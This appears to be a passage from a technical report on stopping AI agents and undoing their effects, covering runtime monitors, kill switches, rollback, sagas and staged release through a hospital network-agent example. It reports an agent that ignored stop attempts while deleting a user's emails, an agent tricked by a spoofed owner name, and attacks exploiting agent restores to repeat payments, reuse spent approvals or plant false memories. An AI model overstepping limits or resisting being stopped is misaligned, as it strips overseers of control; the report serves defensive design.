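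The method depends on distinguishing what is allowed now from what is still recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, so it is in an allowed state, but no braking can save it. A state is recoverable only if the fallback controller, starting from there, can keep the system within its limits from then on. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, which in simplified notation is:

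u = u_complex, if the predicted next state is in S

u = u_fallback, otherwise

Here u is the command that reaches the machine and S is the set of recoverable states. The monitor has to switch to the fallback while it can still reach a safe state, which may be well before anything looks wrong.

Suppose a car approaches a wall at a steady 30 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels another 3 metres between checks, so the monitor has to apply the brakes once the car is less than 78 metres from the wall. If it waited until the car was 20 metres away, it would be too late to prevent a collision, even though none had happened yet.

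This arrangement suits AI because nobody has to fully verify the complex controller. A manufacturer can replace the model without repeating the safety proof, as long as the machine, its limits and the fallback stay the same. The fallback does need some kind of guarantee, but *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace advance proof of its safety, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

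### Why network and office tasks fit less well

The car's monitor needs only a few measurements and a formula to predict the next state. Physics also limits how far the car can move between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to use this limit, in which the designer shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the system could move in one step. A computer network has no such limit. One command can empty a working database, so there is no equivalent of the car's 78-metre mark at which to switch. The check has to come before the command, as it does with an approval gate.

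Open-ended tasks also often lack a fallback like the verified controller that can brake a car. No controller can take back a patient's record from everyone who has received it. There is also no formula for determining whether an email will mislead a surgeon. Even for vehicles, most runtime assurance covers matters such as collisions and road boundaries. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes these from whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission.

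Parts of the hospital agent's job are bounded enough for a similar arrangement. If a regular connection test on the pump network failed, a small program could block the agent's changes and restore the last tested firewall rules. Unlike a true Simplex system, it would act after the boundary had been crossed, so it could limit an outage but not prevent one. It also wouldn't address mistakes outside the network, such as ordering forty valves.

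### Kill functions in automated trading

Automated trading software acts faster than people can supervise, and regulators already require firms to be able to stop it. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without those records, it would have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty algorithm.

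In *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, allows firms to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button connected to all their systems, as long as a single decision can withdraw all orders or any subset of them. It also recommends gradual procedures where a sudden withdrawal could disrupt the market.

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 focuses more on preventing bad orders from reaching the market. Brokers with market access need automatic controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. These controls are more like an approval gate than a stop button. EU trading venues must add their own protections, including limits on how many orders each member can send per second.

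A kill function cannot reverse trades that have already gone through, and such trades caused Knight Capital's losses in 2012. Suppose a faulty algorithm places orders for 100,000 shares and buys 40,000 before the firm stops it. Cancelling the remaining orders still leaves the firm with 40,000 shares it didn't want. If the price falls by 50 pence before the firm can sell them, it loses £20,000. Cancelling could even increase the loss if it removes orders that would have offset the position.

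Trading is a useful precedent because it shows that a large industry can build fast, selective stops into automated systems. But exchanges accept a standard cancellation for an unexecuted order, and they report clearly which orders went through. The hospital's agent uses dozens of tools, and many of them have no standard way to cancel a pending action and don't report clearly which actions went through.

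### Who can stop the agent, and how the order gets through

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, lost control of an agent that was deleting her emails. The agent had instructions to confirm before acting, and her attempts to stop it from her phone failed. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she stopped it only after running to the computer that hosted it and ending its processes there.

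An agent can also be too easy to stop. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. It concludes that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter or get around. Those controls should also check who gave the order. A message in the agent's chat meets neither requirement, because the model has to interpret it and may not be able to identify the sender.

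The hospital can authorise different people to stop different parts of the agent's work. A nurse could block the agent's changes to her own ward's network, where a mistaken stop would do little harm, while the duty officer could stop the agent everywhere. Restarting the agent should require more authority than stopping it. In Microsoft's identity system, a sponsor, the person answerable for an agent, can disable it, but only an owner or administrator can enable it again, according to Entra Diff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026).

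The hospital agent maintains the network that would carry the order to stop it, so one wrong rule could cut the duty officer off from the gateway. She needs another route, such as a separate management network that the agent cannot change, or a physical switch in the server room. The hospital should test that route with the main network disconnected.

Neither would help with a sub-agent at a field clinic that has lost its link to the hospital. The clinic's gateway can instead let the sub-agent's permission expire unless the hospital keeps renewing it. If each renewal lasts one minute, a sub-agent working at 20 actions a minute can take at most about 20 actions after the link fails, compared with 1,200 if each renewal lasts an hour. But a short renewal period also stops useful work whenever the link drops for a minute, and an enemy who can jam the link can stop that work at will. The clinic's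 network has to be able to run safely without the agent, or its staff will be tempted to make the renewals last for days.

### The harm of false stops

The hospital's first monitor raised about 29 false alarms a day. If each one stopped the agent and an engineer needed ten minutes to check and restart it, the agent would be out of action for nearly five hours a day. Security updates would fall behind, and staff might switch the monitor off.

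An automatic stop is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm it is likely to cause:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the alarm is true, H is the harm that stopping would prevent if the alarm is true, and C is the harm that stopping would cause if it is false. For the hospital's first monitor, p was about 0.9%, so stopping was worthwhile only if H was at least 105 times C. With a narrower task and a second check, p rose to 64%, and stopping was worthwhile if H was a little over half of C.

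Making C smaller is often the easier way to satisfy this condition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers provide interventions ranging from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it or shutting it down completely. An uncertain alarm on Ward 6 could block changes to that ward's firewall while the agent continues to read reports and work elsewhere. A lost connection to the patient monitors could stop all changes at once.

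Requiring more authority to restart the agent than to stop it also affects C. If the only administrator who can restart the agent goes home at six, a false alarm at seven keeps it stopped until morning. The hospital needs someone with that authority on every shift, and enough engineers to do the agent's urgent work by hand while it is stopped.

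## Undoing the agent's effects

The hospital agent's changes remain after the duty officer stops it. Suppose it confused the Ward 4 and Ward 6 gateways for the full 45 minutes and took 900 actions in that time. Most of these only read or tested something, but 180 altered entries in the equipment database, 40 altered firewall rules and 5 ordered network cards from a supplier. Meanwhile, staff and other software wrote valid records, such as pump inspections and service notes, to the same database at a rate of 50 a minute.

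The hospital's engineers have three main ways to repair the damage. They can restore a snapshot of the whole database, use a log to reverse the agent's changes one at a time, or take compensating actions, such as cancelling the orders. They may well need more than one, since restoring the hospital's database doesn't cancel an order at a supplier.

### Restoring a snapshot

A copy-on-write file system can take snapshots quickly. It writes changes to new blocks of storage and leaves the old blocks as they were, so a snapshot only has to record which blocks were in use at that moment. Restoring the snapshot makes those blocks current again.

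The drawback is that everyone else's work since the snapshot disappears too. The number of valid records lost is:

L = w × (T + g)

Here w is the rate at which others write valid records, T is the time from the agent's first error to the restore, and g is the time between the last clean snapshot and that error. If the server takes a snapshot every 15 minutes, g is between 0 and 15 minutes. To remove 180 wrong entries, the hospital would lose between 50 × 45 = 2,250 and 50 × 60 = 3,000 valid records.

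More frequent snapshots would not help much here. Even with a snapshot every minute, the rollback would lose up to 2,300 records because nobody noticed the error for so long. If an alarm went off after 2 minutes and the agent was stopped after 7, the rollback would lose 350 to 1,100 records, and the snapshot interval would account for most of the loss in the worst case.

T also keeps growing until the restore begins. If the engineers spend half an hour deciding what to do while staff carry on working, another 1,500 records will be lost. The engineers can prevent this by blocking new entries early and asking staff to record them on paper.

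The hospital also has to keep snapshots for longer than it takes to notice a fault. The three snapshots taken during the 45 minutes all contain some of the agent's errors, so if the server kept only its newest three, no clean copy would remain. The agent must not be able to delete snapshots, because it could then erase both the database and its backups and leave nothing to restore.

Before restoring anything, the engineers should take a snapshot of the damaged database. This preserves the evidence and lets them later copy the lost inspections and service notes back from it.

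*Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) cites product documentation for several commercial tools that can help undo an agent's effects. According to their makers, E2B and Daytona can snapshot the sandboxes in which agents work, while Neon and Dolt let users branch a database so that an agent can work on a separate version. The paper notes that the sandbox snapshots do not cover outside services.

### Undoing only the agent's changes

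The engineers can avoid most of the loss by reversing only the agent's 180 database changes. They can find these changes and the old values in the audit log if the agent has its own identity and the log records what each entry contained before the change.

For each entry, the repair software compares the current version number with the one the agent's change produced. If they match, nobody has edited the entry since, and the software can restore the old value. Comparing the contents instead would be unsafe, because a technician may have since checked a pump, found that it really was on Ward 4 and saved the same text again.

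The 180 entries might divide up like this:

| Since the agent's change | Entries | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has edited or used the entry | 150 | Restore the old value automatically |
| A technician has edited a different field | 20 | Restore only the field the agent changed |
| A technician has edited the same field | 6 | Ask the technician which value is right |
| Someone has used the wrong value for another decision | 4 | Restore the value, then review the decision |

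The last ten entries would take a person half an hour at three minutes each, and that time is worth spending to keep at least 2,250 valid records.

Finding the four entries that affected other decisions is the hardest part. Suppose a technician saw a pump listed on Ward 4 and moved its next inspection to the Ward 4 schedule. She wrote to a different record, so her change isn't in the agent's log. The hospital could find it only if the database also recorded what each person read before writing, and many databases don't.

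Errors can also spread further. If every wrong entry, including the new ones, leads on average to 0.1 more, the original 180 become 180 / (1 − 0.1) = 200. Without a record of reads, the engineers would have to look for the extra 20 by hand, perhaps by checking every record written by anyone who opened one of the 180 entries.

If the log lacks the old values, the engineers can restore a clean snapshot to a spare machine and copy the values from there. They could instead restore the main database and replay every change in its journal except the agent's. But the replay would repeat the technician's mistaken schedule change, because she made it with her own account.

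### Compensating actions and sagas

The supplier has the five orders for network cards, so restoring the hospital's records does not cancel them. The hospital has to request a cancellation, which is a compensating action.

When a task has several steps like this, their order matters. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for such tasks in 1987, called the saga. Databases normally protect a group of changes with a transaction, which makes either all of them or none, and often locks the data until it finishes. A task that takes hours would lock everyone else out. A saga divides the task into short transactions, each with its own compensating action. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write the sequence as:

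T(1), T(2), …, T(n), C(n), …, C(2), C(1)

Each T is a step and each C is the action that compensates for it. Suppose the hospital agent has to replace the gateway on Ward 4:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a spare gateway in the stockroom | Release it |
| 2 | Book an electrician | Cancel the booking |
| 3 | Add a firewall rule for the new gateway | Remove the rule |
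| 4 | Register the gateway with the pharmacy system | Remove the registration |

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before running T(i), the software writes the step, its inputs and its compensating action to a log that survives a crash.
2. It runs T(i) and logs the result, because C(i) may need details such as a booking number.
3. If T(i) fails and retrying doesn't help, the software runs C(i−1), C(i−2) and so on, back to C(1).
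4. If a compensating action fails, the software retries it, and eventually passes it to a person.

If registration fails, the software removes the firewall rule, cancels the electrician and releases the gateway, in that order. If it released the gateway first, another ward could install it while the rule still let it into Ward 4's network.

A saga can fail to clean up for several reasons:

- A step has no compensating action. If the agent has told patients' families about the outage, nobody can make them unaware of it. The hospital can reduce this risk by putting such steps last, after everything likely to fail has succeeded.
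- The result of a step is unknown. If the registration times out, compensating from step 3 could leave it in place, so the software has to ask the pharmacy system what happened, or first send a removal request that does no harm if there is nothing to remove.
- Someone acts on an unfinished saga. The electrician may turn down another job because of the booking, and then lose a day's pay when the hospital cancels it.
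- The log is incomplete, for example because the agent made a change without going through the gateway.
- No step fails. All 180 of the agent's database changes succeeded, so the algorithm never began to reverse them.

An ordinary saga handles a task that fails partway. An agent can complete every step of the wrong task without an error message, so the most important case for agents is undoing a task that has already finished.

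### Agents that compensate for their own actions

Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found that only 27 (6%) offered any rollback mechanism, while 269 (62%) dealt with retrieving stored information. They had searched specifically for work on rollback, deletion and authority, so the share offering rollback across the whole field might be even smaller.

The sampled works pay much more attention to storing and retrieving information than to repairing it. Ding and colleagues did not choose the works at random, so the sample's proportions cannot be generalized to all research. In a check of 236 works, two coders agreed on about 82% of the labels for stages such as retrieval and rollback, so the exact count could shift a little. Rollback's share rose from zero in 2023 to just under 10% in the later works. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information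 became corrupted, or what resources it required.

Among the systems that do attempt it, STRATUS, described by Kang and colleagues, comes closest to handling a mistake that produces no error message. It repairs faults in short transactions, saving the state at the start of each one and keeping a stack of the actions taken. If the problem's severity score is worse at the end of a transaction, an "Undo Agent" reverses the actions in the stack; otherwise the changes stay.

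The hospital could use the number of offline pumps as its score. If that number rose from 12 to 20 after the agent changed three rules, the software would reverse the changes without waiting for a nurse to call. If each transaction were limited to 10 actions, the software would check the score every 30 seconds. But like the connection test, the score would miss a rule that exposed the pumps to the visitors' network.

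Chang and Geng's SagaLLM plans a task in advance and uses a language model to work out the compensating actions. It also records which steps depend on which others, and under what condition. After a failure, the software follows these dependencies to find the steps that need compensation. If the electrician cancelled, for example, it could keep the spare gateway reserved and replan only the work that depended on the visit. Separate agents with narrower contexts check the plan, because Chang and Geng do not trust a language model to validate its own work.

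Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's compensation method on their simulated customer-service tasks. It raised the task score in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and business and lowered it in the other 11. They caution that their version is an adaptation, not a validated copy.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles recovery instead of leaving it to the model. The software logs every tool call. When a call fails, it retries the call if the fault is temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it reverses everything in the log, latest action first, and reports its actions to the agent. A developer or tool supplier can name the compensating tool in advance, such as "cancel_flight" for "book_flight". Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to find one.

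The researchers added three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention, and ran each three times with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Task | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM, modified | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs while machines fail temporarily | 0/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Schedule jobs when machines fail permanently | 0/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Cancel two flight bookings after the third fails | 0/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

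RAC did best, but with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, it no longer outperformed an agent with recovery instructions on these tasks. Both succeeded in every run of the two scheduling tasks and failed every run of the flight task. None of the four methods worked with GPT-5.4 on the flight task, which had two completed steps to reverse and most resembled a real saga. Perera and colleagues attribute the decline to hallucination and say that firm conclusions need more results.

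The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain, because Perera and colleagues could not get its published code to run, received no reply from its developers and repaired it themselves. In an extra test without limits on computation, the repaired version replanned ten times and took 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions. If a real supplier charged for cancellations, those actions would be worse than the original fault.

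RAC's clearest success was on simulated telephone-company tasks, where it fully completed 99% of runs, compared with 1% for the plain agent and 2% for SagaLLM. The other two often gave up and passed the customer to a person. On a broader measure that could also count these handoffs as success, SagaLLM scored 100% and RAC 99%. In a hospital, a safe handoff to a person may be the better result.

Two of RAC's design choices would be risky in safety-critical settings. It reverses everything in the log, including correct work unrelated to the failure. And if it can't find a compensating tool, it treats the original action as having had no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that harmless tools, such as one that prints text, would not cause errors. But RAC would also treat rebooting a patient-monitoring system as harmless, because no tool can undo a reboot.

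### Restoring files and outside records together

An engineer who restores an agent's files but not the services it used can end up with records that contradict each other. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that cleans up a database and writes a report of its changes. If the engineer restores only the earlier version of the report, the agent's changes remain in the database.

Their system, Planarian, combines snapshots with compensating actions to prevent this. To save a "statepoint", it waits for current tool calls to finish, freezes the agent's sandbox, and saves the files and running programs, along with a count of the agent's calls to outside services. To return to a statepoint, it stops the sandbox, reverses the outside calls made since the statepoint, newest first, and restores the files and programs.

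For databases, a proxy between the agent and the service makes each change reversible. It saves the affected rows, makes the agent's change, and records which rows the change touched, all in one transaction. If the agent deletes a pump's entry, the proxy can restore the saved row, and it can delete any entry the agent adds.

Unlike RAC, Planarian rejects any change to an outside service unless it has a way to reverse that change. This is the safer default for the hospital agent, but it would also block legitimate reboots, so the hospital would need to send those to its approval gate.

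Planarian guarantees consistency only if nobody else changes the data that the agent uses. In the hospital's equipment database, others change that data 50 times a minute. If a technician corrected one of the agent's entries before the restore, the proxy could overwrite her correction with the saved row. The hospital would have to add a version check like the one for selective undo.

Guo and colleagues measured how much longer tasks took with a snapshot after each tool call than with none. They recorded agents' tool calls and replayed them, so each method handled the same work:

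| Tasks | Planarian | Full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system-administration tasks | 1% longer | 20% longer |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Under 3% longer | 59% longer |
| 50 database tasks, with outside changes reversed | 3% longer | Not tested |

The time is short partly because Planarian saves only what has changed and partly because it does so while the agent waits for its model to respond. A faster model would leave less time for saving. The prototype can reverse changes only in databases, which are among the easiest outside services to restore.

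Agents can also use statepoints to retry a task. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to an earlier point scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't, and in two other games 1.4 times as much. Some of the gain came from taking snapshots, which changed the timing of the games and raised scores even when the agent couldn't return. These tests measured speed and game scores, so they don't establish how completely Planarian would repair a real mistake.

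### Repeated payments and spent approvals

Restoring only an agent's working state sometimes fixes a failed task. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. These counts, which also rest on a language model's judgement, support Planarian's design, which leaves the agent's context in place and adds a note about what failed.

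A restore that removes the context is more dangerous, as with the agent that loses its record of one valve order and places another. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how someone could exploit this:

1. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob.
2. The agent makes up a unique reference number and the bank completes the payment.
3. The agent asks Bob's service for a receipt, and the service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent.
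4. The surrounding software restores the agent to a point before the payment.
5. The agent pays again with a new reference number, so Bob receives $1,000.

Banks and other services try to prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, a unique identifier sent with each request. The service stores the key with its answer, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored answer without repeating the action. This works for an ordinary program that resends the same request. But a restored agent writes the request from scratch, and if it makes up a different key, the service treats the payment as new. Even with the model's randomness set to zero, small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

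In tests with simulated services, Zheng and colleagues found that all 10 restored runs paid twice, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. They set the crash to happen just after the payment, so the tests show that the flaw exists but don't measure how often it occurs in use. They also reviewed reports about 12 agent frameworks and found no framework that ensured an outside action happened exactly once.

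Restoring an agent can also bring back authority it has already used. In another of the researchers' examples, a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a malicious employee restores the agent to a point when it still held the token and tells it to delete Bob's data. If the service checks only that the token is genuine, it accepts the token again. This worked in both of the researchers' attempts. When the service kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt.

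Zheng and colleagues propose a defence called ACRFence, which records each irreversible tool call in an effect log. Restoring the agent does not erase this log. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the agent is repeating a payment, ACRFence returns the original answer without sending the request again. If the agent tries something different, such as paying someone else, ACRFence blocks the call until someone starts a separate branch of the task. It also warns the agent about tokens it has already used. Zheng and colleagues have not built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the language model could make mistakes or be fooled by an attacker.

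*Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out formal rules for resuming an interrupted agent, tests how well five frameworks follow them with three storage systems, and provides a repair based on a similar distinction between repeating an action and starting a new branch. Security research on restoring agents is at an early stage. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) finds that earlier work, including ACRFence, does not provide a comprehensive security analysis.

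The hospital can avoid some of these problems without asking a model to compare requests. Its gateway could create the key for each order from the fault report and the part needed, such as "report 8841, network card for the Ward 4 gateway". If a restored agent ordered the same card again, the order would get the same key however it was worded, and the hospital's gateway would block it. It would also block a legitimate second order if the first card arrived broken, but a person could then approve a new key.

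The gateway should also keep a record of used approvals that does not change when the agent is restored. This precaution is easy to undo by accident. Zheng and colleagues cite a reported fault in HashiCorp Vault, software that stores passwords and tokens, in which a single-use token reappeared after an administrator restored a snapshot. If the hospital restores the gateway itself, it should cancel every approval issued before the restore.

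### Other agents, outside parties and disclosed data

Undoing one agent's work is harder when several agents share systems. Zheng and colleagues cite a user's report that the undo function in Cursor, a programming tool, also reversed the work of unrelated agents. In the hospital, the pharmacy's agent might add a firewall rule that depends on one of the 40 rules the network agent changed. Restoring the old rule could then cut off the pharmacy.

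*SAFEFLOW* (2025) proposes locks and a map of dependencies for this situation. An agent must hold the lock on a shared resource before changing it, and urgent tasks get priority. When a step fails, the software finds the later steps that depended on it, notifies them and reverses or replans only that part of the work. However, each lock must cover as little data as possible and be held only briefly. If the hospital agent had locked the whole equipment database for 45 minutes, staff could not have entered any of their 2,250 records.

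Chang and Geng accept weaker separation between concurrent tasks than a database transaction provides, because long tasks would otherwise block each other. Other agents can then use a result that the saga may later cancel. One remedy is to mark such results as provisional. The pharmacy's agent could read the new firewall rule but would not rely on it until the network agent's connection tests had passed.

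People and companies outside the hospital don't have to cooperate with a reversal. If the supplier has shipped three of the five network cards, the hospital can cancel the other two and return the three it was sent. With a 10% return fee on cards that cost £200 each, it loses £60. The supplier may also have turned away another customer who needed the cards, and the hospital can't undo that.

Disclosing information is even harder to undo, and the best repair depends on whether the hospital can make the leaked information useless. If the agent attached a fault report with a patient's name to one of its orders, the hospital can ask the supplier to delete the report but can't verify that every copy is gone. The hospital can make a leaked password useless by changing it.

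After restoring the old text of the 40 firewall rules, the engineers still need the firewall's traffic records for those 45 minutes to check whether anyone used the openings. They should copy the records before anything overwrites them. If the records show a connection from the visitors' network to a pump, the pump needs an inspection even though its firewall rule is correct again.

### When a compensating action fails

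When there are many changes to reverse, some attempts will probably fail. The hospital has 225 altered entries, rules and orders. If each reversal works 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all 225 work on the first attempt is 0.99²²⁵, or about 10%. If retries raise the success rate of each reversal to 99.99%, the chance that all 225 work rises to about 98%. Each retry should use the same idempotency key as the first attempt, or the hospital may cancel one order twice and the supplier may apply the second cancellation to something else.

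Retries do not help if the time for cancelling has passed or the agent has lost the necessary permission, which the officer may have just revoked to stop it. The repair software therefore needs its own identity, with permission to run only the compensating actions in the log.

In Perera and colleagues' published algorithm, RAC stops reversing changes and reports an error when a compensating action fails, which leaves earlier changes in place. This is sensible if undoing them depends on the failed reversal, but a supplier's refusal to cancel an order for a network card should not stop the hospital from restoring its firewall. With a dependency map like SagaLLM's, the software could continue undoing all changes unrelated to the failure.

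The same map would let the engineers repair the most dangerous effects first. If they worked in strict reverse order, they would cancel an order from minute 44 before restoring a firewall rule from minute 2, while the pumps on Ward 6 stayed disconnected. If the two changes are independent, they can safely restore the rule first.

Sometimes finishing the task does less harm than undoing it. If the agent has installed the new gateway and only the registration has failed, a technician may be able to register it by hand in five minutes, while removing the gateway would disconnect the ward for longer. The repair software should therefore pause before a reversal that would interrupt a working service, so that the engineers can choose to finish the task instead.

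Once the software has finished, an independent check should compare the database, firewalls and supplier's orders with the log. Each of the 225 changes needs to be recorded as restored, compensated, deliberately kept or unresolved. Someone on the next shift has to take responsibility for the unresolved ones, because a pump listed on the wrong ward can miss an inspection months later.

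## Staged release, return to an earlier version and recovery drills

Repairing the hospital agent's 225 changes does not fix the agent. Before it resumes work, the engineers have to fix the cause or return to an earlier version known to work. With an ordinary program, going back often means reinstalling older code. An agent has more parts, and some can change without anyone at the hospital installing anything.

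### What makes up a version

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, divides an agent's configuration into its model, prompts, memory, tools, orchestration (the logic that organises its work) and governance constraints. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also counts runtime images, which are stored copies of the software environment an agent runs in. For the hospital agent, the parts might be:

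| Part | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One exact, dated model version | The supplier |
| Instructions | Version 31 of the standing instructions | The network team |
| Tools | change_rule, with its description and settings | The network team and the tools' makers |
| Permissions | The role "ward firewall editor" | The security staff |
| Memory | A saved note that Ward 4's pumps use port 8443 | The agent, during any task |
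| Safeguards | Monitors, approval rules, the supplier's content filters | The hospital and the supplier |
| Surrounding software | The agent framework and its runtime image | The network team |

The version number in the audit log should point to a list that specifies all seven. If the number identifies only the framework's code, two agents that behave quite differently can both appear as "version 3.4".

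Reverting one part can produce a combination that nobody has tested. Suppose version 3.5 introduced a new model that always checks which ward a gateway serves, so the network team deleted the instruction to do so. If an engineer restores only the old model after problems overnight, it will run without the instruction it needs. With an old and a new setting for each of seven parts, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, and the hospital has tested two of them.

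Some mismatches produce an error. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of its programming interface rejects any request that sets "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. Software written for an older model may therefore fail as soon as it calls a newer one. The missing reminder is more dangerous because the agent would keep running.

The engineers should therefore revert all the parts together, except permissions and security fixes. If the hospital withdrew a permission last week because an intruder had used it, reinstalling last month's version must not restore it. The restored agent should get only the permissions that appear in both the old list and the current one. The old version with these reduced permissions is also an untested combination, but its most likely fault is a refused tool call, which does less harm than a permission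 restored by mistake.

Memory must be handled separately because corrupted memory remains after the model is replaced. Suppose the agent saved a note on Tuesday that the Ward 6 gateway belongs to Ward 4. If the engineers replace the model on Friday and keep the memory, the new model will read the note and may edit the wrong firewall again. An attacker can exploit this by planting a false memory, which influences every later task that retrieves it.

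*ChronoMem* (2026) reports that existing methods for managing agents' memory control how it changes but cannot automatically restore an earlier snapshot of the whole memory. Its own system keeps numbered versions and lets a user ask for one in ordinary language. In a hospital, an exact version number would be safer, since a misunderstood request could restore the wrong snapshot. The engineers also have to choose a snapshot taken before the false note was written, which may mean going back further than the last model change. They can then review the later notes and restore the accurate ones.

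### Giving a new version authority in stages

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends phased deployment, in which an agent's access and autonomy grow step by step. Operators evaluate the agent continuously to decide when to widen its authority and when to take some of it back. The hospital's plan for version 3.5 might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Stage | Authority | Condition for advancing | Condition for going back |
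|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Proposes actions, which the gateway records without running | Engineers judge 490 of 500 proposed actions sound, and none dangerous | One dangerous proposal |
| Small share | Handles 5% of tasks, limited to firewall changes it can undo exactly | 299 tasks with no serious error | One serious error, or one fault the monitors missed |
| All routine work | Handles every such task | Three months within agreed error limits, and a successful recovery drill | Errors above the limit in any week |
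| Wider authority | Also patches servers and orders parts, with approval gates | None; the hospital reviews it quarterly | One unapproved irreversible action |

Observing an agent's proposals without running them is safe, but it leaves much of the agent's work untested. If the gateway never runs a proposed firewall change, the agent never receives the result, so the engineers cannot learn how it would have responded to a failure. They can learn some of this by running the proposals on a copy of the network.

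Giving a new version a small share of tasks limits the harm but slows the discovery of faults. Suppose the hospital has 400 suitable tasks a day and gives the new version 20 of them. If a fault affects 1% of tasks, the chance that it appears in none of 299 tasks is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. The hospital would therefore need 15 days, half the period in the Pentagon's 30-day model adoption rule, to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once. Leaving out the intensive-care wards makes the trial safer, but it then provides no direct evidence about intensive care.

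The hospital has to set these conditions before it sees any results, or a team that wants the new version will find reasons to excuse a poor score. Lonkar turns this into a rule. Engineers freeze the candidate version, then test it on fresh tasks that nobody used to develop it. Writing Δ for the difference in average score between the candidate and the version it is compared with, they adopt it only if:

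- Δ ≥ δ for at least one main objective, where δ is the smallest improvement worth having.
- Δ ≥ −ε for every protected ability, where ε is the largest loss the hospital will tolerate.
- The candidate passes every mandatory check, such as limits on its permissions.

A high score cannot make up for a failed check. For protected abilities, the hospital compares each new version with a fixed reference version. If it compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a 2-point drop each time, the score could fall by 20 points over ten updates without breaking the rule.

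Small losses are hard to rule out. Lonkar uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded scores from independent tests. If each task's score lies between 0 and 1, and both versions attempt the same *n* tasks, the margin of error for a one-sided test at 95% confidence is:

margin = √(2 × ln(20) / n)

A margin of 0.05 requires about 2,400 tasks, before allowing for scoring errors. If the two versions scored the same on all those tasks, the hospital could conclude only that the new version is at most 5 points worse. Other statistical methods may need fewer tasks, but they make stronger assumptions. Lonkar has tested the framework only in a statistical simulation, not on a real agent.

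Taking authority away from an agent should require much less evidence than granting it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If version 3.5 makes one serious error during its 5% trial, the gateway can return it to observation immediately, and the engineers can work out later whether the error was bad luck.

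### Knight Capital's failed reversal

Staged release also depends on checking that each stage went as planned. On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after an incomplete software update, and an attempt to reverse the update made the fault worse. The order router involved did not use AI, which makes the mechanism easier to follow.

The router received customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges until it had filled them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, gives this timeline:

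- In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
- In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was full. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
- From July 27, 2012, Knight installed new code in stages on the router's eight servers, for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on August 1. A technician missed one server, and no second person checked.
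- From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- At 9:30 a.m. the market opened. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth sent child orders without stopping.
- While the orders continued, staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers, and those servers began to do the same.
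- After about 45 minutes, Knight stopped the orders.

The reversal failed because Knight had reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to each order. The flag switched on the new function in the new code, but it switched on Power Peg in the old code, which was therefore harmless only while no orders carried the flag. Staff removed the new code without changing the orders' settings, so orders with the flag kept arriving and activated Power Peg on servers that had been working properly.

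The router turned 212 parent orders into over 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had unintentionally sold about $3.15 billion of others. The final loss averaged over $10 million for each minute of the fault. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under its market access rule.

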